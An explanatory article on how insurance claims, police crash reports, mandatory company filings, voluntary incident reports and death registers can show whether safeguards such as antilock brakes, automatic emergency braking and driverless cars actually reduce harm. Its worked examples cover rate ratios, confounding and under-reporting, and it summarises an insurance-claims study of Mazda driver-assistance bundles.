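# How insurance claims, incident reports and population records show whether a deployed AI safeguard reduces harm

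## What it means to show that a safeguard reduces harm

A safeguard is a feature or a whole system deployed to prevent harm or make it less severe. Examples include seat belts, software that brakes a car before it hits a pedestrian, and filters that stop a chatbot from answering dangerous requests. Developers usually test a safeguard before release and get a score, such as a stopping distance or the share of dangerous requests refused. These scores don't measure whether fewer people are harmed once the safeguard is in use. Evidence of that comes from outcome records, such as insurance claims, crash reports and death certificates, which document harm that occurred.

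Insurers, road-safety agencies and epidemiologists worked out how to use such records long before they were applied to artificial intelligence (AI). They needed to because a safeguard can do well in tests without reducing injuries, as is well documented for antilock brakes.

### Antilock brakes on the track and on the road

A driver who brakes hard in an emergency can lock the wheels. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead however the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. An antilock brake system (ABS) senses when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies that wheel's brake many times a second. Between 1988 and 1991, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, tested 14 vehicles at a track in Ohio with ABS on and then off. *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for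 Passenger Cars* (Kahane, 1994) reports that no vehicle swung out of line in 494 straight-line panic stops with ABS on. With ABS off, vehicles swung out of line in 72 of 88 stops on a wet road sealant. ABS shortened the typical stop by 5% on dry concrete, 14% on wet asphalt or concrete and 43% on the wet sealant, but lengthened it by 28% on gravel.

Insurers were the first to check ABS cars against outcomes. In January 1994 the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research body that American car insurers fund, compared 1992 models that had ABS as standard with the 1991 versions of the same models, which did not offer it. General Motors made all seven models, according to *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* by Evans, who worked for the company. The Roanoke Times put the number of claims at about 95,000. HLDI compared claim severity, the average payment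 per claim, and claim frequency, the number of claims per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could have occurred, measured here in insured years. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Lock Brakes Slammed by Insurance Study* reported at the time that neither figure differed between the cars with ABS and those without.

A General Motors spokesman called the data "cursory". Kahane had a better objection, which was that HLDI had combined all kinds of crashes, including many low-speed ones in which ABS could hardly matter. An average effect of zero might therefore hide a benefit in some crashes and a harm in others. A Canadian analysis of insurance claims, cited by Evans, gives another reason to be careful with averages. There were 9% fewer claims with ABS, but the average payment was 10% higher, so the insurers' total bill would have barely changed (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1).

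Kahane separated the crashes by type and found offsetting effects. Cars with ABS had 14% fewer police-reported collisions with other vehicles on wet roads than the same models without it, and 24% fewer fatal ones. But nonfatal run-off-road crashes, in which a single car rolls over or hits something like a tree, rose by 19%, and fatal ones by 28%. The net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. The insurers' own safety institute, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, then examined nearly 1,000 fatal crashes involving 41 models. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Says Death More Likely With Anti-Lock Brakes* reported that occupants of ABS cars had a 45% greater chance of dying in a single-vehicle crash and a 6% greater chance in a crash with other vehicles.

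In 1991, Congress told NHTSA to consider new brake standards, including standards for antilock brakes (ABS). In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Antilock Brake Systems for Light Vehicles* (1996), NHTSA indefinitely postponed deciding whether to require ABS, citing the mixed crash results and the cost.

In NHTSA's second update, around 2000, the only statistically significant increase in fatal crashes still associated with antilock brakes (ABS) was in rollovers of light trucks and vans. Kahane and Dang (2009) noted in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* that the newer estimates for run-off-road crashes still showed an increase, but were no longer statistically significant, partly because they used only two or three years of data. With thirteen years of data, they found a smaller increase for cars than the first estimates had shown.

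| Fatal crashes, cars with ABS against the same models without | Kahane, 1989–93 | Kahane and Dang, 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with other vehicles on wet roads | −24% | −12% (at-fault cars; includes snow and ice) |
| Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | −27% | −13% (includes animals) |
| Run-off-road crashes | +28% | +9% |
| All fatal crashes | near zero | −1% (compatible with zero) |

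Fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads, where ABS is most likely to activate, and by 4% on dry roads, which chance could explain. This pattern makes it harder to attribute the increase to something unrelated to the brakes, but Kahane and Dang said they had no convincing explanation for it. They also found that ABS reduced involvements in crashes of all severities combined by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks and vans, a benefit that the early claims data had not shown.

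### The chain from a passed test to harm avoided

Stopping distance is a surrogate measure, which researchers use in place of harm because it is easier to observe. A surrogate is useful only to the extent that improving it also reduces harm. For a safeguard to prevent harm, it must be present and switched on, encounter the hazard it was built for, and respond correctly. People must also not change their behaviour in ways that cancel the gain. The history of ABS is relevant to each of these conditions.

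A safeguard can reduce harm only where it is present. According to NHTSA, only 6.5% of new cars sold in the United States had antilock brakes (ABS) in 1989, compared with 55.5% in 1994, so even an excellent device could not have changed the national death toll much in 1989. Researchers also need to know which cars have the safeguard. Kahane generally had to leave out models on which ABS was optional, because the vehicle identification number in the crash files did not show whether a particular car had it.

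A vehicle can have a safeguard that isn't working. ABS has no everyday off switch, and the closest thing to evidence that it goes unused is that some members of the public told NHTSA they worried repairs would be so expensive that some owners wouldn't fix a broken system. Nobody seems to have measured how many didn't. Whether an installed safeguard is working matters more for features that a driver can turn off from a menu.

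The hazards on the road also differ from those on the track. ABS does nothing for a car that is standing still when another car hits it, or for a driver who never brakes. Locked wheels were the only cause of slewing on the track, so preventing lock-up prevented all of it, but drivers on the road also skid because they take bends too fast. In Missouri crash reports that Kahane examined, skidding featured in 4.85% of dry-road crashes without ABS and 3.14% with it, a sizeable drop but not the complete prevention seen on the track.

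Whether ABS works correctly depends on the driver as well as the machine. NHTSA's test drivers were experts who knew what was coming. Ordinary drivers had learned to pump the brakes, which defeats ABS, and some mistook the pedal's shudder for a fault. An NHTSA telephone survey found that many drivers did not know what ABS did or whether their car had it. Kahane and Dang recount an analysis by the economists Harless and Hoffer, who traced nearly all of the early increase in run-off-road crashes to drivers who had been drinking. In 1993–95, these drivers had 64% more fatal crashes in ABS cars than expected, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. A British survey by TRL, a transport research laboratory, partly fits the idea that knowledge mattered. Men up to 55 who drove ABS cars reported fewer accidents the more they knew about the system, but older men with ABS reported more accidents than older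 men without it, however much they knew.

Many people's first explanation was that drivers who trust their brakes might drive faster or follow more closely, a response researchers call risk compensation. When NHTSA staff measured speeds at the roadside, drivers with ABS were slightly faster at every site, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Risk compensation remains possible but poorly supported. ABS can also shift harm from one kind of crash to another without anyone driving more recklessly. Evans estimated that on wet roads ABS cut the risk of running into the car ahead by 32% but raised the risk of being hit from behind by 30%, because the following driver may not be able to stop as quickly. Both figures are uncertain, especially the second.

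A safeguard that does well in tests can reduce total claims by much less. In a hypothetical example, a safeguard prevents 80% of the crashes it was built for, works in 90% of the cars that have it, and targets a type of crash that makes up 40% of all claims. It then prevents 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 29%, of claims. If drivers also become a little less careful because they have the safeguard, and claims for other types of crash rise by 10%, the net reduction is about 23%.

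### Rates, ratios and what would have happened otherwise

To measure a net reduction one needs rates. Take another invented example, in which people suffer 40 harms in 10,000 units of exposure without a safeguard and 30 harms in 10,000 units with it. The units could be insured vehicle years, miles or months of use. The rate ratio is the rate with the safeguard divided by the rate without it:

(30 / 10,000) ÷ (40 / 10,000) = 0.75

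Effectiveness is one minus the rate ratio, given as a percentage reduction in a named kind of harm, so here it is 25%. It can be negative: the rate ratio of 1.09 for fatal run-off-road crashes with ABS means an effectiveness of −9%. The kind of harm must be named because effectiveness can differ greatly from one kind to another. ABS cut cars' at-fault collisions with other vehicles on wet, snowy or icy roads by 37%, counting crashes of every severity, but did not change the total number of fatal crashes.

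With only 40 harms in one group and 30 in the other, we can't tell whether a 25% difference is real. The usual approximation gives the logarithm of the rate ratio a standard error of √(1/40 + 1/30), or about 0.24, so the 95% range for the ratio is roughly 0.47 to 1.20. That covers anything from about half the harm to a fifth more. With ten times the exposure and ten times the harms, the range narrows to about 0.65 to 0.87, which excludes 1, the ratio for no effect. Outcome studies therefore need to be large. HLDI's *Evaluation of motorcycle antilock braking systems* (2025), for example, draws on more than 2 million insured years.

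A safeguard reduces harm if the same people, over the same period and on the same roads, would have suffered more harm without it. Even a large dataset cannot show what would have happened. A driver who stops in time files no claim, so the prevented crash does not appear in the records. Researchers instead estimate a benchmark, the rate of harm expected without the safeguard under the same conditions, and compare the observed rate with it.

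A raw count doesn't provide that comparison, so it can't show whether 30 harms is many or few. Suppose that use of the safeguard in the example doubles to 20,000 units and that it works as well as before. The count rises to 60, which is more than the 40 harms in the group without the safeguard, and a newspaper could truthfully report that harm had doubled. A count can also fall for reasons unrelated to the safeguard, such as less driving or a mild winter.

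Dividing by exposure adjusts for the amount of use. It doesn't adjust for confounders, which are differences between the compared groups, other than the safeguard, that also affect harm. For example, many vehicle models got frontal air bags within a year of getting antilock brakes (ABS). Air bags make some otherwise fatal crashes survivable, so an analyst who ignores them will credit ABS with lives that air bags saved. Kahane and Dang point out that none of the earlier analyses had adjusted for this.

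Evans estimated the combined effect of two other confounders. In Texas, the ratio of wet-road to dry-road crashes was 26% lower for the 1992 models with ABS than for the 1991 models without it. But the 1992 cars were also newer, and few of them were on the road in January 1992, so they missed some of that winter's weather. Evans made the same comparison for other 1991 and 1992 cars that did not switch to ABS between model years in the same way, and found a ratio 10% lower for the 1992 cars. Dividing the first result by the second (0.741 / 0.902 = 0.822) left a reduction of 18% for the brakes, if ABS made no difference on dry roads, which is nearly a third less than the original 26%.

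The people who buy an optional safeguard can also confound the comparison. If careful people are more likely to pay extra for it, its buyers will have fewer crashes even if it does nothing. HLDI (2014) checked for this with optional ABS on motorcycles by looking up the riders' car insurance claims. Motorcycles with ABS made up 26% of the exposure among riders with no car claims and 32% among riders with the highest rate of car claims, so careful riders were, if anything, less likely to choose ABS. Random assignment would remove the problem, and a research team once randomly assigned ABS to Munich taxi drivers, but such experiments are rare. The benchmark usually has to come from records kept for another purpose.

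Cars are the best place to study how well such records can show whether AI reduces harm. ABS measures wheel speed, not anything outside the car, and works only when the driver brakes. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which detects an imminent collision and brakes without the driver, has to recognise what is in front of the car, and a driverless car has to do so for the whole journey. Both rely on machine perception, so they can make errors such as missing a pedestrian or braking for a shadow. Insurers, police forces and health authorities were already recording harm on the roads before this software arrived, and researchers can often measure exposure in miles or insured years. Few other uses of AI have both established records of harm and a good measure of exposure.

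## Choosing a record of harm and knowing what it misses

Suppose a car hits the back of another at a traffic light, crumpling the bumper and leaving the driver in front with a sore neck. Either owner may file an insurance claim. A police officer may write a report, and if software was driving, the company responsible may have to notify a federal agency. If the neck is fractured, a hospital will record an admission. Or the two drivers may settle for cash and leave no record of the crash.

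The records therefore give different counts of the same harm. The table compares five kinds of record. A record has matured once most of its late entries and corrections have arrived.

| Record | Who files it | What triggers an entry | Exposure recorded? | Time to mature | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | The policyholder or the injured party | A covered loss that someone decides to claim for | Yes, in insured years | Months for vehicle damage, often years for injuries | Owners pay for small losses themselves to protect their premiums; some claimants exaggerate |
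| Police crash reports | A police officer, or sometimes a driver | An injury, or damage above a state threshold, that comes to police attention | No | Months to a year or more | Drivers avoid the police to escape penalties or higher premiums |
| Reports that companies must file | The manufacturer or operator | The company learns of an event that meets a legal definition | Often not | Days to weeks, then updates | Fines encourage full reporting, but a company can report only what it learns of |
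| Voluntary or press-based reports | Anyone, such as a pilot, patient or journalist | Someone thinks the event worth reporting | No | No fixed point | Publicity and promises of immunity attract reports; fear of blame deters them |
| Population registers | Doctors, hospitals and coroners | A death, hospital admission or cancer diagnosis | Population size, but rarely use of the safeguard | A year or more; cancers can take many years to appear | Payment rules affect how hospitals code diagnoses |

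### What each motor coverage pays for

Insurance claims have the advantage of a built-in denominator. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) measures exposure in insured vehicle years, so one car insured for a year counts the same as two cars insured for six months each. The study covers about 11.3 million insured vehicle years. This unit measures use imperfectly, because a car driven 20,000 miles in a year counts the same as one driven 5,000.

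An American auto insurance policy combines several coverages, and the coverage that pays can indicate who caused the crash. If driver A hits driver B from behind, A's collision coverage pays for A's car, as it would if A had hit a tree. A's property damage liability coverage pays for B's car, and A's bodily injury liability coverage pays for B's injuries. A's medical payment coverage pays for injuries to A and A's passengers. A claim under either liability coverage suggests that the insured driver was at fault, so a safeguard that stops a car from hitting others should reduce these claims. Medical payment claims are weak evidence of fault, because A's passengers can be hurt whoever caused the crash.

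Injury claims work this way in the 33 states with traditional tort systems, where the at-fault driver has the first obligation to pay. The other 17 have no-fault systems for injuries, in which each car's own policy includes personal injury protection. This pays up to a set amount for injuries to that car's occupants, whoever caused the crash. B's sore neck would lead to a claim on B's policy, and there might be no injury claim on A's. The Highway Loss Data Institute therefore analyses bodily injury liability and medical payment claims only in the tort states, and personal injury protection claims only in the no-fault states. It excludes the District of Columbia, which has a hybrid system, from the injury analysis. Michigan applies no-fault rules to vehicle damage as well, so it has no property damage liability claims to analyse.

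An analyst who pooled claims from tort and no-fault states could credit a useless device with a large benefit. In an invented example, cars with and without the device injure other people at the same rate, 10 injuries per 1,000 insured years. In tort states all 10 lead to bodily injury liability claims, and in no-fault states only 2 do. If 60% of the cars with the device are in no-fault states, their claim frequency is 5.2 per 1,000 insured years. If only 20% of the cars without it are in no-fault states, their claim frequency is 8.4. The rate ratio is 0.62, so the device appears to be 38% effective, but the difference comes entirely from where the owners live.

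Claims have other gaps. The data insurers send the institute don't include the type of crash, so a study can't separate out rear-end collisions, for example, whereas Kahane could compare crash types for antilock brakes. Collision policies also have a deductible, the part of each loss that the owner pays, and an owner with a $1,000 deductible has no reason to claim for a $700 bumper repair. Injury claims take time to settle, so the institute counts both claims that insurers have paid and claims for which they have only set money aside.

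### Crashes that nobody reports

Police reports describe how a crash happened, but the police hear about only some crashes. Drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, a threshold that varies by state, and many don't report even those. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an article by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

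A telephone survey that NHTSA completed in 2010 gave a lower figure. It collected details of 2,299 crashes, including 697 that nobody had reported to the police. After weighting the answers, the agency estimated that about 30% of crashes went unreported, compared with 47% in its 1981 survey. It's hard to say whether the IIHS or NHTSA estimate is more accurate, because IIHS gives no source for its figure and people may forget minor crashes or prefer not to mention them to an interviewer.

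Whether police miss 30% or 50% of human drivers' crashes can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose police files contain 100 crashes by human drivers over a certain mileage, and a company that reports every impact lists 150 for its own cars over the same mileage. Without adjustment, the company's cars crash 50% more often. If the police miss 30% of human crashes, the true human total is about 143 and the company's cars crash 5% more often. If the police miss half, the human total is 200 and the company's cars crash 25% less often.

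Scaling up the total in this way is crude because the missing crashes aren't a random sample. According to the US National Academies, a crash may not reach police records because the drivers settle privately, only one vehicle is involved, the damage is below the legal minimum for reporting, or no injury is obvious at the scene. Fatal and serious crashes are more likely to reach the police than minor ones, so a correction based on all crashes would overstate the number of missing deaths and understate the number of missing minor crashes.

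Under-reporting is less of a problem when the same share of harms goes unreported in both groups. In the earlier example of 40 harms without a safeguard and 30 with it, losing half of each leaves 20 and 15, so the rate ratio is still 0.75. But the 95% range widens from 0.47–1.20 to about 0.38–1.46.

Researchers can also count only harms that are hard to leave out of the records, such as deaths. Population registers suit this purpose because doctors and coroners certify deaths whether or not anyone complains or files a claim. However, the count is much smaller. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that crashes in the United States in 2019, including unreported ones, caused 36,500 deaths and 4.5 million injuries and damaged 23 million vehicles. For every death there were about 120 injuries and 630 damaged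 vehicles, so a study limited to deaths needs far more exposure to detect the same percentage reduction. Death certificates also don't show whether the car had automatic emergency braking, so researchers have to link them to another file to find out.

### What companies must report about automated driving

Records of driverless cars have had the opposite fault, because they included contacts that few human drivers would report. The main American source is NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO), which has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. It covers both driverless systems and partial automation, which steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash or during it.

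The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. A car that contributes to a collision between two others also counts as involved. Early versions of the order set no minimum amount of damage for driverless systems, so a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as having crashed, as IIHS points out. IIHS researchers examined 736 public-road crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which the automation was engaged, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

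NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, narrowed the duty to report crashes. Companies now have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, if any vehicle involved strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deploys. For driverless systems, the five-day rule also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Less serious driverless crashes go into a monthly report if the company expects the damage to exceed $1,000. The monthly report also includes crashes below that amount if the driverless car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object.

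The reports therefore mainly omit minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a driverless car, often one that is standing still. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that "fender bender" reports were less likely to help investigators. That is a sensible reason for a regulator looking for defects, but the omission complicates research. Without any change on the road, the number of reports can fall in June 2025, and the share of reported minor crashes in which the driverless car did the striking can rise.

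Companies face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, which gives them a strong reason to comply, but they can report only crashes they know about. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, some manufacturers receive data from a car almost immediately after a crash, while others depend on the owner to tell them. This difference matters most for partially automated cars, because private individuals own most of them. A manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes even if its cars are no more dangerous.

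The amended order still doesn't require companies to report mileage or fleet size. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add mileage, saying the order was "an early-warning mechanism" and wasn't designed for comparing technologies. The agency can ask for mileage during an investigation, and it argued that requiring it from everyone would change the order's focus and increase the burden. Two months later David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes, since an investigator can start looking into a possible defect from a single crash report, but nobody can calculate a crash rate from reports alone. The amended order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

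### What reports can do without a denominator

Aviation has spent fifty years learning from incident reports that can't be used to calculate a rate. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the FAA, pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can file a report when they believe something compromised safety. In return, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for unintentional violations if the person reports within 10 days and has had a clean record for the previous five years. The waiver excludes accidents and crimes. NASA removes names from the reports and destroys the originals.

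The system is good at finding hazards that nobody was counting. It had received 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts by the end of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway, so that crews would not mistake closed pavement for a route in use. After another, the FAA confirmed that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and arranged a correction. A few clear descriptions are enough to identify such hazards, regardless of how many flights passed without trouble.

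The number of reports is a poor guide to danger. The system received about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023, but that doesn't mean flying had become 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The offer of immunity also affects what people report, since a pilot who may have broken a rule has more to gain from reporting than one who saw something odd. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, suggest that anonymous submission could encourage more reports to AI incident databases too. Those reports still wouldn't show how much the AI systems were used, which is needed to calculate a rate of harm.

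Drug regulators learn more from such reports by comparing them with one another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects in its Adverse Event Monitoring System, formerly called FAERS. Patients and health professionals report voluntarily, and manufacturers also submit reports, according to Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*. Manufacturers file an expedited report when an event is serious and not listed on the drug's label.

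Analysts then look for a side effect that makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio, shown here with invented counts.

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 | 960 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 198,000 |

The odds that a report about drug X concerns liver injury are 40/960, or 0.0417. For all other drugs they are 2,000/198,000, or 0.0101. The reporting odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second:

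(40 / 960) ÷ (2,000 / 198,000) ≈ 4.1

The logarithm of this ratio has a standard error of √(1/40 + 1/960 + 1/2,000 + 1/198,000), or about 0.16, which gives a 95% range of roughly 3.0 to 5.7 for the ratio itself. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, so an analyst would read the 40 reports to look for a cause.

The ratio doesn't show how often drug X injures the liver. The calculation is the same whether the 40 reports come from ten thousand patients or ten million. The ratio also changes with reporting habits. If a news story doubles the number of liver reports for drug X to 80, the ratio doubles to about 8.3 even if no more patients fall ill. If patients instead send in 2,000 extra reports of nausea, the ratio drops to 1.3 and the signal nearly disappears. For the same reason, a ratio below 1 is not evidence that a product prevents harm.

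The FDA warns that its database contains duplicates and unverified reports, that a report doesn't prove the drug caused the event, and that nobody can use the reports to estimate how often an event occurs. On a page about the older system, the FDA adds that publicity and the time a product has been on the market influence reporting. A new safeguard could attract many reports simply because it is new.

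### Checks before using a record

A researcher comparing two groups should first check that the same event would enter the record for both. Equal legal thresholds don't guarantee this. A bump that only scratches the paint on an ordinary car can break an expensive sensor on a driverless one and push the damage above $1,000. The coding rules in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crashes, therefore include a separate flag for crashes that damaged only sensors. Under these rules, coders also assume that a person would not have called the police unless the description contains evidence to the contrary, such as an injury or damage to an absent owner's property.

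The two groups should also cover the same period and the same places. Repair costs rise, so a fixed $1,000 threshold includes slightly milder crashes each year. The newest injury claims may also not have reached the insurer yet. Reporting thresholds and fault rules differ between states, and city streets have different hazards from rural highways, so a national average is a weak benchmark for a fleet in four cities.

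Exposure has to be known for both groups and match the harms counted. For instance, a crash rate for driverless cars shouldn't include miles driven with a human supervisor on board. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

The hardest condition to verify is that the safeguard doesn't itself change reporting. In the earlier example, there were 40 harms without a safeguard and 30 with it. If people normally report half of them, but the safeguard includes a camera and owners with footage to support their case report 60%, the record will contain 20 harms without the safeguard and 18 with it. The safeguard will then appear to reduce harm by 10% instead of 25%. A change in reporting can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Automatic braking that slows a car without stopping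 it may reduce the damage to below the reporting threshold, so a crash that still happened isn't counted. Researchers can look for such effects by separately analysing crashes that people have little choice about reporting, such as those that kill someone or require an ambulance.

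## Comparing insurance claims for vehicles with and without a safety feature

Insurance claims pass most of these checks when the safeguard is a feature on an ordinary car. The same insurers record claims and exposure for cars with and without the feature, under the same rules and over the same years. A researcher still has to find out which cars have the feature and adjust for other differences between the two groups. The Highway Loss Data Institute has a standard procedure for this, which it used to estimate the effects of ten features or combinations of features in its study of 2015–23 Mazdas.

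### Finding out which cars have the feature

Vehicle identification numbers don't show which optional extras a car has, as Kahane found with antilock brakes, but manufacturers' records do. Mazda gave the institute the identification numbers of cars that had at least one driver assistance feature, and the institute used them to link each car's equipment to its insurance record. It counted any other Mazda in the study as unequipped. It left out hybrid and electric cars because Mazda had not supplied information about their equipment.

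The four-wheel-drive CX-5 accounted for about a third of the study's 11.3 million insured vehicle years. The claims come from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States, according to IIHS (2024).

Mazda sold many of the features only in packages, so the institute assigned each car it studied to one of six feature bundles. Every bundle includes front automatic emergency braking (AEB) and forward collision warning, which alerts the driver before the car brakes. Larger bundles add features such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and lane departure prevention, which steers a drifting car back. The institute dropped cars with rare combinations because there were too few for a reliable estimate.

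It could estimate four other features separately from the bundles. Cars with one of these features, blind spot detection with an alert for cross traffic behind the car, account for 86% of the exposure, while cars with any of the six bundles account for about 60%. So at least 26% of the exposure came from cars with blind spot detection and no bundle, which is enough to separate the feature's effect from the bundles' effects.

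### How a regression turns claims into percentages

Comparing the raw claim rates of cars with and without a bundle would be misleading because newer cars have more features and claim rates change from year to year. In the Mazda data, the collision claim rate was 12.5% lower in 2020 than in 2023, and 46% higher in 2015, after adjusting for the other factors. A regression estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. For claim frequency, the institute used a Poisson regression, which has this form:

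expected claims = exposure × exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is 1 if the car or driver has a certain characteristic and 0 otherwise, and each b is a coefficient that the regression estimates from the data. The Poisson distribution describes how much a count of independent events varies by chance around its expected value. Its variance equals its mean, so if claim counts vary more than that, the confidence ranges will be too narrow.

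One of the characteristics is the combination of model and model year, so the regression compares a 2018 CX-5 with other 2018 CX-5s. The others are the calendar year, the state, the number of registered vehicles per square mile, the insurer's risk category, and the age group, sex and marital status of the driver named for rating the policy. For collision claims, the institute also adjusted for the deductible.

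Because the coefficients are in an exponent, their effects multiply. A driver aged 14–24 has 1.30 times the collision claim rate of one aged 30–39, and a single driver has 1.20 times the rate of a married one. A single driver under 25 therefore has about 1.56 times the rate of a married driver in their thirties, other things being equal.

The same conversion gives the effect of a safeguard. The coefficient for the most basic bundle, which has only front AEB and forward collision warning, was −0.0265 for collision claims:

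exp(−0.0265) − 1 = −0.026, or −2.6%

The rate ratio is 0.974, so the effectiveness is 2.6%. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.0059, so its 95% range is −0.0380 to −0.0150. These limits correspond to a reduction of between 1.5% and 3.7%.

The institute modeled claim severity with a gamma regression, which suits amounts that are always positive and include a few very large values. Half of Mazda collision claims in 2024 cost less than $4,750, but a tenth cost $18,541 or more. The coefficients convert to percentages in the same way, so a coefficient of 0.04 means the average claim costs about 4% more.

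### What the Mazda study found

All six bundles reduced collision claims and property damage liability claims. The table compares cars with each bundle to cars with none. Overall losses are the average amount insurers paid per insured year.

| Bundle | Collision claim frequency (95% range) | Collision overall losses | Property damage claim frequency | Property damage overall losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
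| A: front AEB and forward collision warning | −2.6% (−3.7 to −1.5) | about 0% | −13% | −10% |
| B: A plus adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning and automatic high beams | −3.7% (−5.3 to −2.1) | +2% | −16% | −14% |
| C: B plus lane departure prevention | −5.5% (−7.1 to −3.8) | −3% | −19% | −21% |
| D: C with front AEB that also detects pedestrians | −16.2% (−24.7 to −6.8) | −14% | −30% | −33% |
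| E: D plus an alert for tired or distracted drivers | −13.2% (−22.7 to −2.5) | −14% | −23% | −27% |
| F: E plus rear AEB | −17.3% (−26.0 to −7.6) | −11% | −39% | −37% |

All the property damage results are statistically significant, but the only significant change in collision losses is the 3% fall for Bundle C. It makes sense that property damage claims fell more, because a driver who runs into the car ahead usually causes one, while collision claims also cover cars that hit trees or posts.

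The evidence on injuries is weaker. Claims for injuries to other people fell by 9% with Bundle A, 18% with B and 21% with C, all statistically significant. They also fell by 21% with Bundle F, but so few cars had it that the fall could be due to chance. Bundle E had a small, uncertain increase.

The ranges for Bundles D, E and F are wide because Mazda made pedestrian-detecting AEB standard from the 2019 model year, which left few similar cars without it to compare. The standard error for Bundle D is nine times that for Bundle A, even though D accounts for 32% of the exposure and A for only 13%. The same problem affects any successful safeguard, because making a feature standard eliminates most of the comparison group, although it also removes the worry that only careful people choose the feature.

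Two features had no detectable benefit. Adding the driver alert to Bundle D didn't reduce claims further, perhaps because the alert works only after about 20 minutes of driving between 41 and 86 mph. Traffic Sign Recognition, which displays speed limits and other signs, didn't significantly reduce any kind of claim. The institute notes that most Mazda drivers with this feature turn off its speeding alarm.

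Cars with Traffic Sign Recognition had 6% more property damage claims, a statistically significant increase. But the study estimated ten effects on each of five types of insurance coverage, and about two or three of those 50 results would be significant at the usual 5% level even if none of the features did anything. Displaying a speed limit seems unlikely to cause crashes, so chance or a difference between drivers is a more likely explanation.

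### Fewer claims, but more expensive ones

Front AEB made the average claim more expensive. With Bundle A, average payments rose by about 4% for both collision and property damage. IIHS's *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* compares 2017–22 models that were identical except for a bundle of assistance features, and reports that the average collision claim cost about 10% more for the cars with the features.

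A feature reduces what insurers pay overall if it lowers the product of claim frequency and severity, the average payment per claim. For all 2020–22 passenger vehicles, HLDI reports 6.1 collision claims per 100 insured years and an average payment of $8,739. The product is about $533 per insured year, which differs from HLDI's published $532 only because of rounding. If a feature had the effects of Bundle F, with 17% fewer claims and a 7% higher average payment, these vehicles would have 5.1 claims per 100 insured years at $9,351 each. Losses would fall 11%, to about $473 per insured year.

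A rise in the average cost of a claim can easily cancel out a small fall in claim frequency. Bundle A reduced collision claims by 2.6%, enough to offset a rise in average cost of only 2.7%. The actual rise was about 4%, so insurers saved nothing under that coverage. Under property damage coverage, a similar rise in cost reduced the saving from 13% to 10%. If the average cost rises by 10%, claims have to fall by more than 9% before insurers save anything. CollisionWeek's *IIHS-HLDI's Moore Says Crash Avoidance Systems Lower Overall Losses* (2026) reports that sensor-equipped vehicles do have sharply lower claim frequency and lower losses overall.

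One reason the average cost per claim rises is that crashes damage sensors, which are expensive to replace. It also rises because these features mainly prevent cheap, low-speed crashes. Suppose 100 claims consist of 50 for $2,000 and 50 for $14,000, an average of $8,000. If a feature prevents 20 of the cheap claims and none of the expensive ones, the average of the remaining 80 is $9,500. The average has risen by 19%, even though no repair costs more and the total bill has fallen by 5%.

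The institute checked this by dividing claims into low, middle and high cost, with the limits at each year's median and 90th percentile. The limits had to change each year because the median Mazda collision claim rose from $1,767 in 2014 to $4,750 in 2024. Bundles A to C slightly reduced low- and middle-cost collision claims but increased high-cost ones, while D to F reduced claims in all three groups. The increase does not necessarily mean that crashes were more violent, because a crash that would have cost $18,000 in 2024 moves into the high-cost group if it also breaks a $1,000 sensor.

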